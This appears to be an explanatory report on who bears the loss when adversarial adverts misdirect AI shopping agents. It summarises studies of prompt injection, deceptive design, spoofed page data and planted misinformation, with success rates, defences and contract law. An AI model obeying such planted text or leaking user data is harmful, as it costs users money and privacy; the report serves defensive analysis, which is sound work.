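# Who is responsible when a web agent is misdirected by an advert: liability and safeguards for AI agents that act for users

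## What does it mean for a web agent to be misdirected, and who is involved?

A web agent is an AI system that carries out a task on websites for its user by reading pages, clicking, typing and sometimes paying. The user describes what they want, such as a hotel room or a pair of headphones, in a sentence or two, and the agent searches, compares options and fills in forms. The agent provider is the company that offers the agent to users, whether or not it trained the underlying AI model.

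A web agent reads text by people its user has never dealt with, such as sellers, reviewers and advertisers. Some of them want the agent to do something other than what its user wants. Misdirection happens when a third party's content causes an agent to do something its user did not ask for or would have refused. An adversarial advert is one made for that purpose. If it works, somebody loses money, and most of the rules for deciding who bears the loss date from when people did their own online shopping.

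AI agents still make only a small share of purchases. Ndidi Oteh, chief executive of the marketing group Accenture Song, said they made less than 1% of US purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026, and thought the share could reach 10% a year later (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*). Both numbers are an executive's remarks, so they are reliable only as an order of magnitude. OpenAI launched its payment feature for agents only in November 2026, at first for US subscribers to its Pro plan and with a security check on every purchase (OpenAI, 2026, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*). Shops disagree about whether to allow agents. Amazon banned Meta's Muse assistant, while the e-commerce company Shopify welcomed it (Goswami, 2026, *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*).

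### How a stranger's words reach the model

A web agent works in a loop. It takes in the current page, its model picks an action, the browser carries out the action, and the agent takes in the resulting page. As *WebAgentGuard* (2026) describes it, the agent receives a screenshot and a processed version of the page's HTML, the code from which a browser builds the page, at each step. It uses these, the user's instruction and its memory of earlier steps to choose the next click or keystroke. Buying one item takes many turns of this loop, as the agent searches, looks through the results, opens several product pages, goes to the basket and checks out.

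Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, write the same thing as a formula, and the formula makes the weakness easy to see. When the agent chooses its action at step *t*, it works from a history

*h*ₜ = {*x*, *o*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂, *a*₂, …, *o*ₜ}

where *x* is the user's task, each *o* is a page the agent has observed and each *a* is an action it has taken. The next action depends on the whole of *h*ₜ. The user's task goes in once, at the start, while the pages keep piling up. By the tenth page the user's sentence is a sliver of a long text, and strangers composed most of the rest.

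A human shopper who sees "buy now" on a banner knows that it is an advert and that nobody has to obey it. According to Wang and colleagues, a web agent has no reliable way to treat the user's words as instructions and the page's words as data, so directives from either source can affect what it does next. Prompt injection exploits this weakness through text or images that the agent reads and treats as instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) similarly traces the problem to the way many applications built on language models combine trusted instructions and third-party data in a single stretch of natural language.

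*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out that in ReAct, a common design in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, page content arrives just as the model is deciding on its next action. A planted sentence can therefore change the agent's actions as well as its conclusions. The agent is often logged in as its user, perhaps with a saved address and payment card. Security researchers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone who lacks authority gets a program to use its own authority on their behalf.

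Users often want a web agent to read text that strangers wrote, so the agent cannot simply skip it. An agent that ignores product reviews, for example, cannot summarise them. A web agent also cannot easily tell in advance which parts of a page to distrust. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Jagielski, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) compare web agents with software that works through fixed programming interfaces, which can learn what its tools do from their definitions without reading outside content. A web agent has to look at the rendered page first, where the site's own buttons appear beside strangers' text. Jagielski and colleagues still think the two can be separated, because the page's underlying structure can show which regions hold outside content before the agent reads any of it. Their system blanks those regions out.

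Misdirecting a web agent resembles an older attack called cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants program code on a legitimate site and other visitors' browsers run it. Site operators learned to filter out such code. *Prismata* (2026) explains that these filters do not work for agents because the planted material is now ordinary language or a picture, and a filter cannot tell an instruction from a description.

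### Misreading, misdirection and theft

Sometimes an agent makes a bad purchase because it has misread its user, without anyone misdirecting it. The card network Visa (2026) tested 22 AI models on 15 shopping tasks, with three attempts at each. The model had to find out through conversation what a customer needed, then buy the right thing or decline to buy. In one task, the customer wants a television and mentions a relative's favourite brand, but doesn't state the budget or several technical requirements. The models failed 42.8% of runs, and 54% of the failed runs ended in a purchase, or a little under a quarter of all runs. Some of those purchases may have suited the customer by luck, since Visa also failed models that bought without uncovering every requirement.

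Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, gives the example of an agent booking a holiday. The agent keeps to a $5,000 budget but books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user authorised the spending, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

Account takeover is another separate problem, in which a thief gets the user's password or card details and gives the orders himself. If an agent is involved, it may work correctly but for the wrong person. Banks have dealt with stolen credentials for decades.

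A web agent is misdirected when the real user gives it a real instruction and somebody else's content turns it away from that instruction. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (Deng, Gui and Zhang, 2026) groups attacks on agents by where the attacker's influence gets in, which is a decent way to tell misdirection from theft. A thief with the password types where the user would type, whereas an adversarial advert sits in a page that the agent reads. What follows covers only misdirection, though it is not always easy to separate from other problems. In the opening example of *Prismata*, a shopper asks for the best-reviewed bow on a site, and a planted review causes her agent to leak her credit card details. If the attacker later goes shopping with the card, that is card theft, even though it began with misdirection. Misdirection is even harder to separate from misreading. When a user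 asks for "a good speaker" and the agent picks the one in the advert, it may be impossible to say whether the advert misdirected the agent or the agent just chose badly.

Misdirection is also wider than prompt injection. Besides planted instructions, *LoginTrap* (2026) lists deceptive interface design and social-engineering contexts as ways to manipulate web agents, and these can steer an agent without any explicit command. *Prismata* has a narrower scope. It excludes fake reviews that merely persuade an agent to prefer one product, because it treats them as a moderation problem older than web agents. That is reasonable for engineers designing a permission system, since an agent that buys a permitted product for a bad reason breaks no permission. But the user loses the same $95 whether the agent was misled by a lie or a hidden command, so false claims count as misdirection too. Ordinary persuasion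 does not count, provided the user would have been content with the result.

### A speaker for at most $100

Later sections return to this fictional example. A user asks her agent to buy a waterproof speaker for at most $100. The agent searches and opens an audio equipment review site, where it encounters an adversarial advert. The example could end in three ways.

In outcome A, the agent buys a $240 speaker. The purchase breaks the only limit the user set, even if the speaker is excellent, and anyone can see this by comparing her instruction with the receipt.

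In outcome B, the agent buys a nearly worthless speaker for $95. The price is under the limit and the listing promised a waterproof speaker, so the agent appears to have done its job, and the user may not notice a problem until the speaker gets wet. This comes close to what Wang and colleagues call "stealthy parasitism", in which an attack succeeds while the agent still completes its assigned task.

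In outcome C, the agent pays nothing but gives the advertiser the user's address and phone number. There is no transaction to reverse or obvious sum to refund, and nobody can undo the disclosure.

The outcomes also differ in how much the advert changed what the agent did. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* separates attacks that hijack the agent's workflow, by adding actions the task never called for, from attacks that manipulate the outcome. Outcome C looks like a hijack, since buying a speaker does not require giving an advertiser a phone number. Outcome B is closer to the second kind, since the agent follows the expected steps of searching, choosing and paying but makes a bad choice. Outcome A is harder to classify because the agent follows the expected steps without applying the limit.

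### The parties along one purchase

The user chooses the agent, lets it use her card, and sets the task and the limit. The agent's provider decides which model runs, what the agent may do without asking, and what checks apply between reading a page and making a payment. The provider is probably also the only party that can keep a full record of what the agent read.

The advertiser is whoever wrote the advert and paid to display it. This could be the seller of the speaker, a marketer who earns a commission on each sale or, in outcome C, someone with nothing to sell who collects contact details. The ad platform is the company that sells the advertising space and delivers the advert to the page. Because the advertiser pays the platform, the platform should have some idea who the advertiser is, and it can reject an advert. The host site is where the advert appears, in this case the review site.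 Site owners commonly rent out a space that an ad platform fills automatically as each page loads, so the review site's staff may never have seen the advert.

The merchant takes the order and ships the speaker. In outcome A, it might be an honest shop that doesn't know how the order came about. In outcome B, the merchant is more likely to be the advertiser or to be working with the advertiser. The issuer is the bank or card company that provides the user's card. It sees the merchant, amount and time, but ordinarily not what the user asked her agent to do. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries payment messages between the issuer and the merchant's bank. It also writes the rules for chargebacks, which are reversals of card payments after a dispute.

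One company can have several of these roles. For example, an online marketplace that sells advertising on its own pages may be the ad platform, the host site and the merchant.

Published accounts of who is harmed tend to include fewer parties. Wang and colleagues divide harm among users, sellers and the shopping platform. Their attackers use reviews, ratings and sellers' product information, so no separate ad platform or card issuer is involved. Wagman lists more parties who might bear a loss: a user whose instruction was unclear, a provider whose model misinterpreted it, a merchant whose own agent bargained the terms down, the platform that ranked the options, and the payment provider. In Wagman's view, no rule currently decides among them. The list omits the advertiser, which is reasonable for a botched holiday, but the advertiser is the main wrongdoer when an advert caused the loss.

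### Contract, payment and fault

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for somebody else, the principal, and owes that principal duties. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, stress that a shopping program is not an agent in this sense. It is software, so nobody can sue it and it cannot be a party to a contract, although under US law it can form contracts on its user's behalf. They add that the company operating the program may be the user's legal agent, depending partly on its terms of service and on how the user set the program up. If so, the company would owe the user a high duty to act in the user's interests.

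The speaker purchase raises three separate legal questions. The first is whether the user and the merchant have a binding contract. The second is whether the user authorised the payment. Payment law has its own tests for this. A payment is unauthorised if the law treats it as made without the account holder's authority, and most of the loss then falls on the issuer or others. The third question is who was at fault, meaning who must compensate somebody else for the loss.

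Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The user might have no refund right against her issuer, because the payment counts as authorised in law, and still have a good claim against the agent provider for careless design. Or the issuer might return the $240 while the merchant insists that the contract stands and she owes the price. Outcome A raises all three questions fairly directly, because the agent exceeded a stated limit. In outcome B, the contract question depends much more on what the merchant said about the speaker. In outcome C, there is no payment to dispute and probably no contract worth enforcing, so the user is left with the question of fault and any rights she has under privacy and data protection law.

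## How do adverts misdirect agents, and how often does it work?

An advertiser can misdirect a web agent by giving it a hidden command, deceiving it, confusing it about which button is which, or feeding it slanted information that breaks no rule. A hidden command is hard to defend as marketing, but slanted information can be hard to distinguish from ordinary persuasion. A later section covers the legal distinction.

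Success rates in published experiments run from 0% to 100%, partly because researchers have counted different things as success. Some counted any click on the advert. Others counted the next action a model proposed, or where it ranked a product. In the speaker example, the user loses money only if the agent goes on to buy something, and fewer experiments follow the agent that far.

### Commands in an advert

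The most direct method is prompt injection, in which the advert contains text addressed to the agent. *AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested what an attacker could do with only an ordinary advertising slot. The attacker could supply only text, images and a link, could not run code, and knew nothing about the agent or its task, whereas earlier experiments had often let the attacker rewrite the web page or know the user's task in advance. The researchers modelled their adverts on Google's display formats and placed them in 72 tasks from VisualWebArena, a set of test websites, and 43 browser tasks from OSWorld, which tests agents on a desktop computer. They counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the advert.

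On VisualWebArena, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o clicked the advert in 73% to 94% of runs, depending on the format in which it received the page. Agents running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 clicked in 31% to 67%. The click rate depended heavily on wording, and the wording that worked presented the click as a step the agent had to take to finish its task. An ordinary coffee advert and one that ordered the agent to abandon its instructions got no clicks, while a fake virus warning drew clicks from GPT-4o in 21% of runs and from Claude 3.7 in 1%. Shrinking the advert from 8% to 4% of the screen cut the click rate from 94% to 38%.

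The agents often recovered after clicking. Given both the page's text and a screenshot, GPT-4o completed about 46% of its tasks with the advert present and 45% without it, so a user who looked only at the result would not have noticed a difference. The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers delivered the adverts from their own server, so no ad platform could reject them. The most successful text was also crude enough that a human reviewer would probably have been suspicious.

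In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) tried to induce nine kinds of harmful action in four agents, including OpenAI's Operator, using text that could be placed in comments, forum posts or adverts. The actions included leaking passwords, sending out files from the user's computer and switching on the camera. Success rates ranged from 80% to 100%. Here too, the text that worked resembled helpful advice about the task. Shapira and colleagues also point out that an attacker could use ordinary ad targeting to reach, for example, the customers of one bank. These attacks resemble outcome C in the speaker example, where the agent gives away personal details and pays nothing.

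People may not be able to see the attack. In *MIRAGE*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) took screenshots from 163 web tasks and altered a patch about 300 pixels square that an attacker could control, such as an advert slot. They changed the picture in small steps, using the model's internal calculations to find changes that made the model more likely to choose the attacker's action. The SeeAct agent, running on four small open models, then chose the exact action and button the attacker wanted in 70% to 97% of tasks. In 300 side-by-side comparisons with cruder attacks, participants picked the MIRAGE picture as the malicious one only 22 times.

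That rate is high, but the attacker needed full access to the model's internals, which the companies behind the leading commercial models do not provide. Each picture took about an hour of computing. The experiment also ended when the model chose its next action, so it does not show how many of these agents would have bought anything.

### Deceptive design and false claims

A dark pattern is an interface design that deceives or manipulates people into doing something that benefits whoever built it. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) gives the example of a shop that sneaks an extra service into a customer's basket, and notes that advertisers as well as site owners can use dark patterns. Dark patterns work on agents for much the same reasons they work on people, but they apparently work on agents more often.

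*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 700 web tasks containing dark patterns, 600 of them generated for the study and 100 taken from real websites. The patterns steered agents to a bad outcome (unexpected spending, a privacy leak or unwanted notifications) in more than 70% of tasks, compared with a human average of 31%. A design that most people avoid may therefore still misdirect most agents, at least agents of that generation.

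In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared deceptive design with prompt injection. A harness is the software around a model that turns web pages into input for the model and the model's answers into clicks. The researchers ran six open-source harnesses with seven models on 187 tasks with deceptive design, including adverts, pop-ups and preselected options, and 158 tasks with prompt injection. They also gave each agent a harmless version of every task and excluded runs where the agent failed that version too, because an agent that cannot fill in a form would otherwise appear secure.

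On this measure, deceptive design succeeded in 35% of runs and prompt injection in 34%. Two commercial agents did better, though both were more vulnerable to deceptive design than to prompt injection. Anthropic's Claude Computer Use took the unsafe action in 22% of deceptive design runs and 17% of prompt injection runs. For Google's Gemini Computer Use, the rates were 26% and 14%.

Some of the tasks contained no attack text. In one, a form for choosing a course included an irrelevant credit card field, which an agent might fill in. Agents using the SeeAct harness took the unsafe action in 50% of the prompt injection tasks that had no injected text, and in 49% of those that did. Wu and colleagues suggest that familiar attack phrases sometimes trigger a model's safety training, whereas a plain form contains no such phrases. An advertiser could therefore collect card details without writing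 anything false or giving the agent an instruction.

False claims about a product are a simpler form of deception. In a small test in *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang and colleagues offered agents three pack sizes of the same soft drink, then added false promotional claims to the picture of the least popular pack and changed nothing else on the page. That pack's share of the agents' choices rose from 10% to 77%. When the page also showed ratings and the promoted pack had a low one, its share was 23%. This is close to outcome B, where the agent stays within the budget but buys the wrong speaker because of the seller's claims.

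### Confusing the agent about which button is which

An agent can follow its user's instruction and still click the wrong button. The software running the agent often gives the model a list of the things on the page, each with an identifying number, and the model replies with the number of the one it wants to click. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that an attacker can corrupt this list by posting a comment or review containing punctuation that resembles the list's formatting. The model may then read part of this text as a new entry in the list, with a number that belongs to a different button.

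Conventional software accepts such an entry only if the formatting is exactly right, but a language model infers the structure, so a rough imitation can be enough.

Choi and colleagues set out the difference from an injected command in a pair of formulas, which in simplified notation are:

Injected command: *M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)

Injected data: *M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

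*M* is the model's output, *I* is its instructions, *T* is trusted data such as the button numbers, *U* is text from strangers and *A* is the attacker's addition. The left-hand sides are identical because in both cases the attacker can only add to the strangers' text. An injected command makes the model behave as if the addition were part of its instructions. Injected data leaves the instructions unchanged but makes the model behave as if the addition had come from the agent's own software.

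Across six models, the technique worked on web page data in 33% to 100% of attempts. The researchers also got Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and an open-source agent called Nanobrowser to click elements of the attacker's choosing. They tested content that users post on websites, but an advert could presumably do the same if its text reached the model in the same list. A purchase made this way could be difficult to reconstruct afterwards, since the record might show a proper instruction and a sensible plan, followed by a click that neither explains.

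Agents that work from screenshots have a similar weakness. In *Magnetic Ads*, a student project at the University of Washington, Navot altered ordinary-looking adverts so that a small image-recognition model located a shop's "add to cart" button inside the advert. The attack stopped working at a different screen resolution, so it is only a proof of concept. Navot also drew visible fake buttons, which fooled GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and an open model called Molmo three times out of three.

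### Truthful text that skews the choice

*Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to steer an agent without putting anything false in the product listing. The seller truthfully states that the product does not contain a particular substance, which is in fact made up. An agent that doesn't recognise the name looks it up and finds pages, planted by the seller elsewhere on the web, that link the substance to a disease. Competing products carry no such assurance, so the agent marks them down.

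Davidson and colleagues call this an "on-policy" attack because the model does what its developer wants at every step. It looks up an unfamiliar term, avoids a possible danger to its user and gives a clear recommendation. The scheme is still a deception because the planted pages are false, but the listing itself complies with the usual rules for sellers.

The researchers tested eight commercial models and four open ones on lists of seven beauty products, food supplements, job adverts or holiday rentals. One item in each list carried the truthful claim, and they mainly measured how often that item reached the top two. The claim had little effect on its own. When a search result described the supposed danger, the Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro moved the item up in most categories. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models, xAI's Grok models and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mostly did not, and sometimes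 moved it down.

Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones from the same company to search for the invented term, so their thoroughness exposed them to the planted material. The researchers supplied the search result themselves, so they assumed that an agent would find the planted pages. That seems fair for a made-up word, since no other pages use it.

When the researchers asked directly, most models noticed that the substance was fictional, but they hardly ever raised the problem while ranking products. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 called the search result fabricated and promoted the item anyway. Telling agents to distrust unfamiliar terms would not help much, because the models could tell invented terms from long-established ones almost perfectly, but not from real terms that had appeared since February 2026. On that second task they scored between 0.56 and 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing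 and 1 is perfect.

This experiment measured rankings, and no agent bought anything. A user who asks only for recommendations can still look at the list and choose for herself. If her agent buys whatever it ranks first, the slanted ranking leads to a purchase, and the result again looks like outcome B.

### From a click to a purchase

*AdInject* treats the click as the decisive step because the attacker controls the next page and can continue the attack there. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ANGLER*, checked what happened after the click. They gave agents ordinary tasks on nine working imitation websites, including versions of the shops Walmart and JD.com, while the attacker pursued a separate goal, such as sending a message, changing an account setting or placing an order. They counted an attack as successful only if the site's own records showed at the end of the run that the attacker's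 goal had been achieved.

Adverts were one of five ways of delivering the attack. The advert contained a link or button, and further text on the next page tried to get the agent to finish the job. These are the results for adverts alone:

| Model | Clicked the advert | Achieved the attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 29.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.0% | 8.3% |
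| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 15.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 34.8% | 14.1% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 54.3% | 6.6% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 55.9% | 38.1% |
| All models | 34.6% | 13.9% |

Overall, only about two in five clicks led to the attacker's goal, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 only one in seven did. Counting clicks can therefore overstate the harm several times, and by a different factor for each model.

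Only 55 of the 326 attacker goals involved a transaction, so even the 13.9% is not a rate of unwanted purchases. On the other hand, the agents could not leave the website they were on, whereas a real advert usually leads to a site that the advertiser controls. *AdInject* may be right that an agent is easier to manipulate on such a site.

It can also be much easier to induce an agent to buy something than these figures suggest, if the user wanted to buy something similar anyway. For *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang and colleagues wrote 264 attacks for a working test shop and ran each three times on two agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, with two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacks planted in the shop's pages succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the agent and model. None of these attacks used paid advertising, but a sponsored listing could carry much the same text.

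One part of the experiment tested whether an attacker could induce the agent to buy a particular product. The attack succeeded in 71% of runs on BrowserUse and 79% on NanoBrowser when that product was in the same category as the one the user wanted, but in 31% and 28% when it was in a different category. An agent sent to buy a speaker is much easier to divert to a rival speaker than to a garden hose, because the attacker only has to change which speaker it buys.

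More capable agents may run into more attacks because they get further. BrowserUse made the induced purchase in 71% of runs when it started at the shop's home page, and in 97% when the researchers placed it directly in front of the planted text. Wang and colleagues think the difference comes from runs in which the agent got lost before it reached the text. Huang and colleagues' results for two GLM models fit the same idea. The models clicked adverts about equally often, but the newer one achieved the attacker's goal nearly six times as often, possibly because it is better at completing tasks of any kind.

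### How much have training and detection helped?

The simplest defence is to warn the agent, but this does very little. *AdInject* added a general warning about distracting content, and then a specific one about adverts, to GPT-4o's instructions, and the agent still clicked in more than 92% of runs. A warning that named the exact button to avoid lowered the rate to 57% when placed next to the user's task, but only to 89% when placed in the developer's standing instructions. In practice, a developer would not know which button to name.

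Training has worked far better, at least for some models. Developers now train models to give text from web pages and search results less weight than text from the user. Davidson and colleagues think this explains why their planted information usually had less effect as a search result than as part of the user's message. Huang and colleagues' results show the clearest progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, clicked the advert in 58% of runs and achieved the attacker's goal in 8.3%. Its 2026 successor, Sonnet 5.5, clicked in 1.8% and never achieved the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol also never achieved it, while the much older GPT-4o did in 29.3% of runs.

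After each run in that experiment, a program also checked how far the attack had got and rewrote the part that had failed, for example by moving the advert or changing the text on the second page. Across all five kinds of attack, these revisions raised the success rate from 15.2% to 20.4%. Advertisers already receive figures on clicks and sales, which a real attacker could use in a similar way.

Adverts may still pose some risk despite the zero successes. Each model had 900 runs, shared among the five kinds of attack, so the advert results probably rest on fewer than 200 runs per model. With 150 runs, for example, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. The program that rewrote the attacks also used a fairly small open model, so a criminal with a stronger model and more than 100 tries per website might do better.

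Progress is uneven as well. GLM-5V-Turbo, which also dates from 2026, achieved the attacker's goal in 38.1% of advert runs, the worst result of the eight models. The two models that resisted adverts completely still achieved the attacker's goal in at least 32% of runs when the attacker's text appeared at the end of the user's own instruction. They seem to have become less likely to trust web pages without becoming much better at recognising a bad request, so a harness that confuses page text with user instructions could undo much of the benefit.

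Injection detectors, often separate AI models, check incoming text for commands before the agent acts on it. Other designs keep strangers' text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. Choi and colleagues tested some of the best existing defences for agents and found that injected commands succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts. Their attacks using corrupted data still succeeded in up to 50% of attempts, because the defences look for instructions and the corrupted text is presented as data. Davidson and colleagues argue that detectors would also miss their method, since a truthful sentence about a missing ingredient contains no command.

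The defences therefore work best against the most blatant adverts. This is a problem for users, because advertisers who want to stay within the law, or appear to, have good reason to prefer subtler methods.

The harness also makes a large difference. Using GPT-4o in both cases, Wu and colleagues found that the Agent-E harness avoided the unsafe action in 84% of runs and Skyvern 2.0 in 43%. These runs included harmful requests from users as well as attacks from web pages. Agent-E was also less capable. Across all models, it had the skill to do 61% of the tasks, compared with 85% for Skyvern 2.0. Further tests by Wu and colleagues supported two measures against attacks from web pages, which were filtering what the model sees and checking its plans against the user's original goal. Of the parties to the transaction, only the agent provider can adopt these measures. A later section covers restrictions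 that the model cannot override, such as spending limits.

### From test sites to real shoppers

These success rates describe what happens once an attack has reached an agent. The risk to a user also depends on how often that happens:

P(loss) = P(exposure) × P(click, given exposure) × P(completion, given a click)

Huang and colleagues' averages give 0.346 for the second term and about 0.40 for the third, which multiply to about 0.139. If, for illustration, one shopping task in 10,000 met an adversarial advert, the attacker would succeed in about 14 tasks per million, and in far fewer with the most resistant models. None of these experiments measures how often agents meet such adverts, which depends on how many advertisers try this and how many of their adverts the ad platforms reject.

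An average would also hide how such losses might be concentrated in time. People differ in which tricks they fall for, but thousands of users may have agents running the same model in the same harness. Davidson and colleagues point out that an attacker can simulate an agent's responses almost exactly. The attacker could privately test hundreds of versions of an advert at little cost and pay to display only the one that works. Losses might then stay close to zero for months and mount quickly in a single week, until somebody noticed the advert and took it down.

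The two studies that followed agents furthest simulated the losses. Huang and colleagues used invented accounts on imitation websites, and Wang and colleagues' test shop had no real customers or payment cards. Choi and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by attacking products that people already have on their computers, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the problems the team reported. Davidson and colleagues say advertising aimed at AI agents is already a commercial practice. They published their own method hoping that developers and platforms would prepare for it before anyone used it on real shoppers.

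## Is the user bound by a purchase the agent was tricked into?

When an adversarial advert works, the merchant receives an ordinary order with the user's name, address and card details, and nothing in it shows what the agent read beforehand. If the merchant is honest, the user is probably bound by the contract, even if the agent exceeded her spending limit. Her position is much better if the merchant wrote the advert or knew about it. In the EU and the UK, she can also cancel most online purchases of goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so it matters less there whether the contract was binding.

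Most of this comes from applying older rules to web agents, and courts could still take a different view.

### Whose act is the agent's click?

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, covers contracts made by software. Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that acts or responds without a person reviewing what it does. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract with each other or with a person, even if nobody knew what the program was doing or what terms it accepted. A web agent that buys a speaker from an online shop seems to fit both sections.

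Under these sections, a contract made by software can be valid, but the merchant still has to show that it binds this particular user. The official comments on UETA suggest that whoever uses the software is bound. One comment, quoted in the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), makes the user of a tool responsible for its results because the tool "has no independent volition of its own".

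The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is less helpful. Under it, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract merely because an electronic agent took part, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not define when an action is attributable, so courts must rely on general contract law and whatever terms the parties agreed.

According to another UETA comment, the intention behind an automated contract comes from "the programming and use of the machine". That works well for a company that runs its own ordering software, but a web agent's provider programs it and a separate user uses it. Proskauer points out that their interests can differ, for example if the provider steers purchases towards a business partner. The person behind an adversarial advert is a third party, whose intention comes from neither the programming nor the use. In outcome A, where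 the agent bought a $240 speaker despite a $100 limit, the user could argue on this basis that the purchase was not her act.

The argument is reasonable, but accepting it would make an honest shop bear the loss from an advert it never saw. Proskauer reads UETA as placing responsibility on the user by default. In one of the firm's examples, which is very close to outcome A, a user asks for running shoes under $100 and the tool pays £250 for a pair from the UK. The user may have to honour that contract and then try to recover the money from the tool's developer.

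Adam Maarec and Meegan Brooks, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, are more cautious. In Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur*, they expect courts to extend UETA and E-SIGN to AI agents, but warn retailers not to assume that every purchase an agent makes will be enforceable. It can be hard to prove afterwards how much authority the user gave.

### Did the agent have authority?

The obvious complaint in outcome A is that the agent exceeded its authority. Agency law has detailed rules for this, but they do not apply directly to software. Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* quotes the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, which defines agency as a relationship that both the principal and the agent must agree to. Software cannot agree to anything, and it cannot pay for its mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a human agent allowed to spend $100 on a delivery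 spends $150, and has to pay the extra $50 if it was beyond his authority. A web agent has no money of its own to repay the extra $140 in outcome A.

A court might still borrow these rules by analogy. A human agent has actual authority to do what the principal asked, plus whatever the agent reasonably understands to be part of the job. By that standard, the purchase in outcome A was unauthorised because it broke the user's stated limit. The agent in outcome B spent $95 on a nearly worthless speaker, but it probably had authority to do so because the user left the choice of speaker to it.

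Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be bound by an agent who lacks actual authority if the third party reasonably believed the agent had authority because of something the principal said or did. Stern and Greenwood think this may be particularly relevant to shopping agents, since a merchant cannot see the user's instructions and has to rely on what the agent does. The shop in outcome A sees a logged-in customer paying with her saved card. The user made both the account and the card available to the agent, so the shop has a good case for relying on them. Her $100 limit makes no difference if the shop didn't know about it.

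The result could be different if the shop did know the user's limit. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) argues for giving agents authority explicitly, partly so that merchants depend less on apparent authority. If the order in outcome A had come with a record of the $100 limit, the shop could hardly claim it believed the agent was allowed to spend $240. The effect of that record would depend on whether a court treats the web agent as a tool or by analogy with a human agent. If it is purely a tool, the order is the user's own, and she needs some other ground for escaping the contract even if the shop knew her limit.

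A user who was not bound at first can become bound later. Stern and Greenwood mention ratification, in which the principal approves an unauthorised act after the fact. Using the $240 speaker for a month could well count as approval, so a user who wants to dispute the purchase should object quickly and leave the speaker in its box.

### Errors and mistakes

Section 10 of UETA lets people undo some errors in electronic transactions. The usual example is a customer who types 100 into a shop's order form when she means 10. She can escape the contract if the shop's system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also report it promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have benefited from them.

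The rule covers an error that an individual makes while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. In outcome A, the user's own electronic agent made the error, and the official comments leave such errors to the general law of mistake. Her lawyer could argue that if the agent's click counts as hers, its errors should too. But most online shops display the total and ask the customer to confirm the order, so even if a court accepted this argument, the agent would have had a chance to correct the error when it saw a page showing $240.

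Section 10 also protects a party who followed an agreed procedure for detecting errors when the other party did not. Proskauer gives human approval of an AI purchase as an example of such a procedure. This protection is unlikely to help ordinary shoppers. They have rarely agreed on any procedure with the shop, and their own side would have been the one that skipped the approval.

Under the general law of mistake, American courts will sometimes undo a contract when only one party is mistaken, most often because the other party knew or had reason to know of the mistake. English law is stricter. The other party must normally have known of the mistake, and the mistake must concern the terms of the contract. A buyer who is wrong about the quality of the goods cannot use this rule, even if the seller knew of the mistake.

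When a merchant's computer accepts an order that no employee has looked at, it is hard to say what the merchant knew. The Singapore Court of Appeal, the country's highest court, faced this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using software. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that supplied most of the exchange's prices, which cut the program off from outside market data. The exchange then calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The seller was B2C2, whose programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when the exchange provided too little data. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

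Thirteen trades went through at around 250 times the market rate, and B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the two customers had been mistaken and B2C2 must have known it. Four of the five judges disagreed and held Quoine liable for breach of contract.

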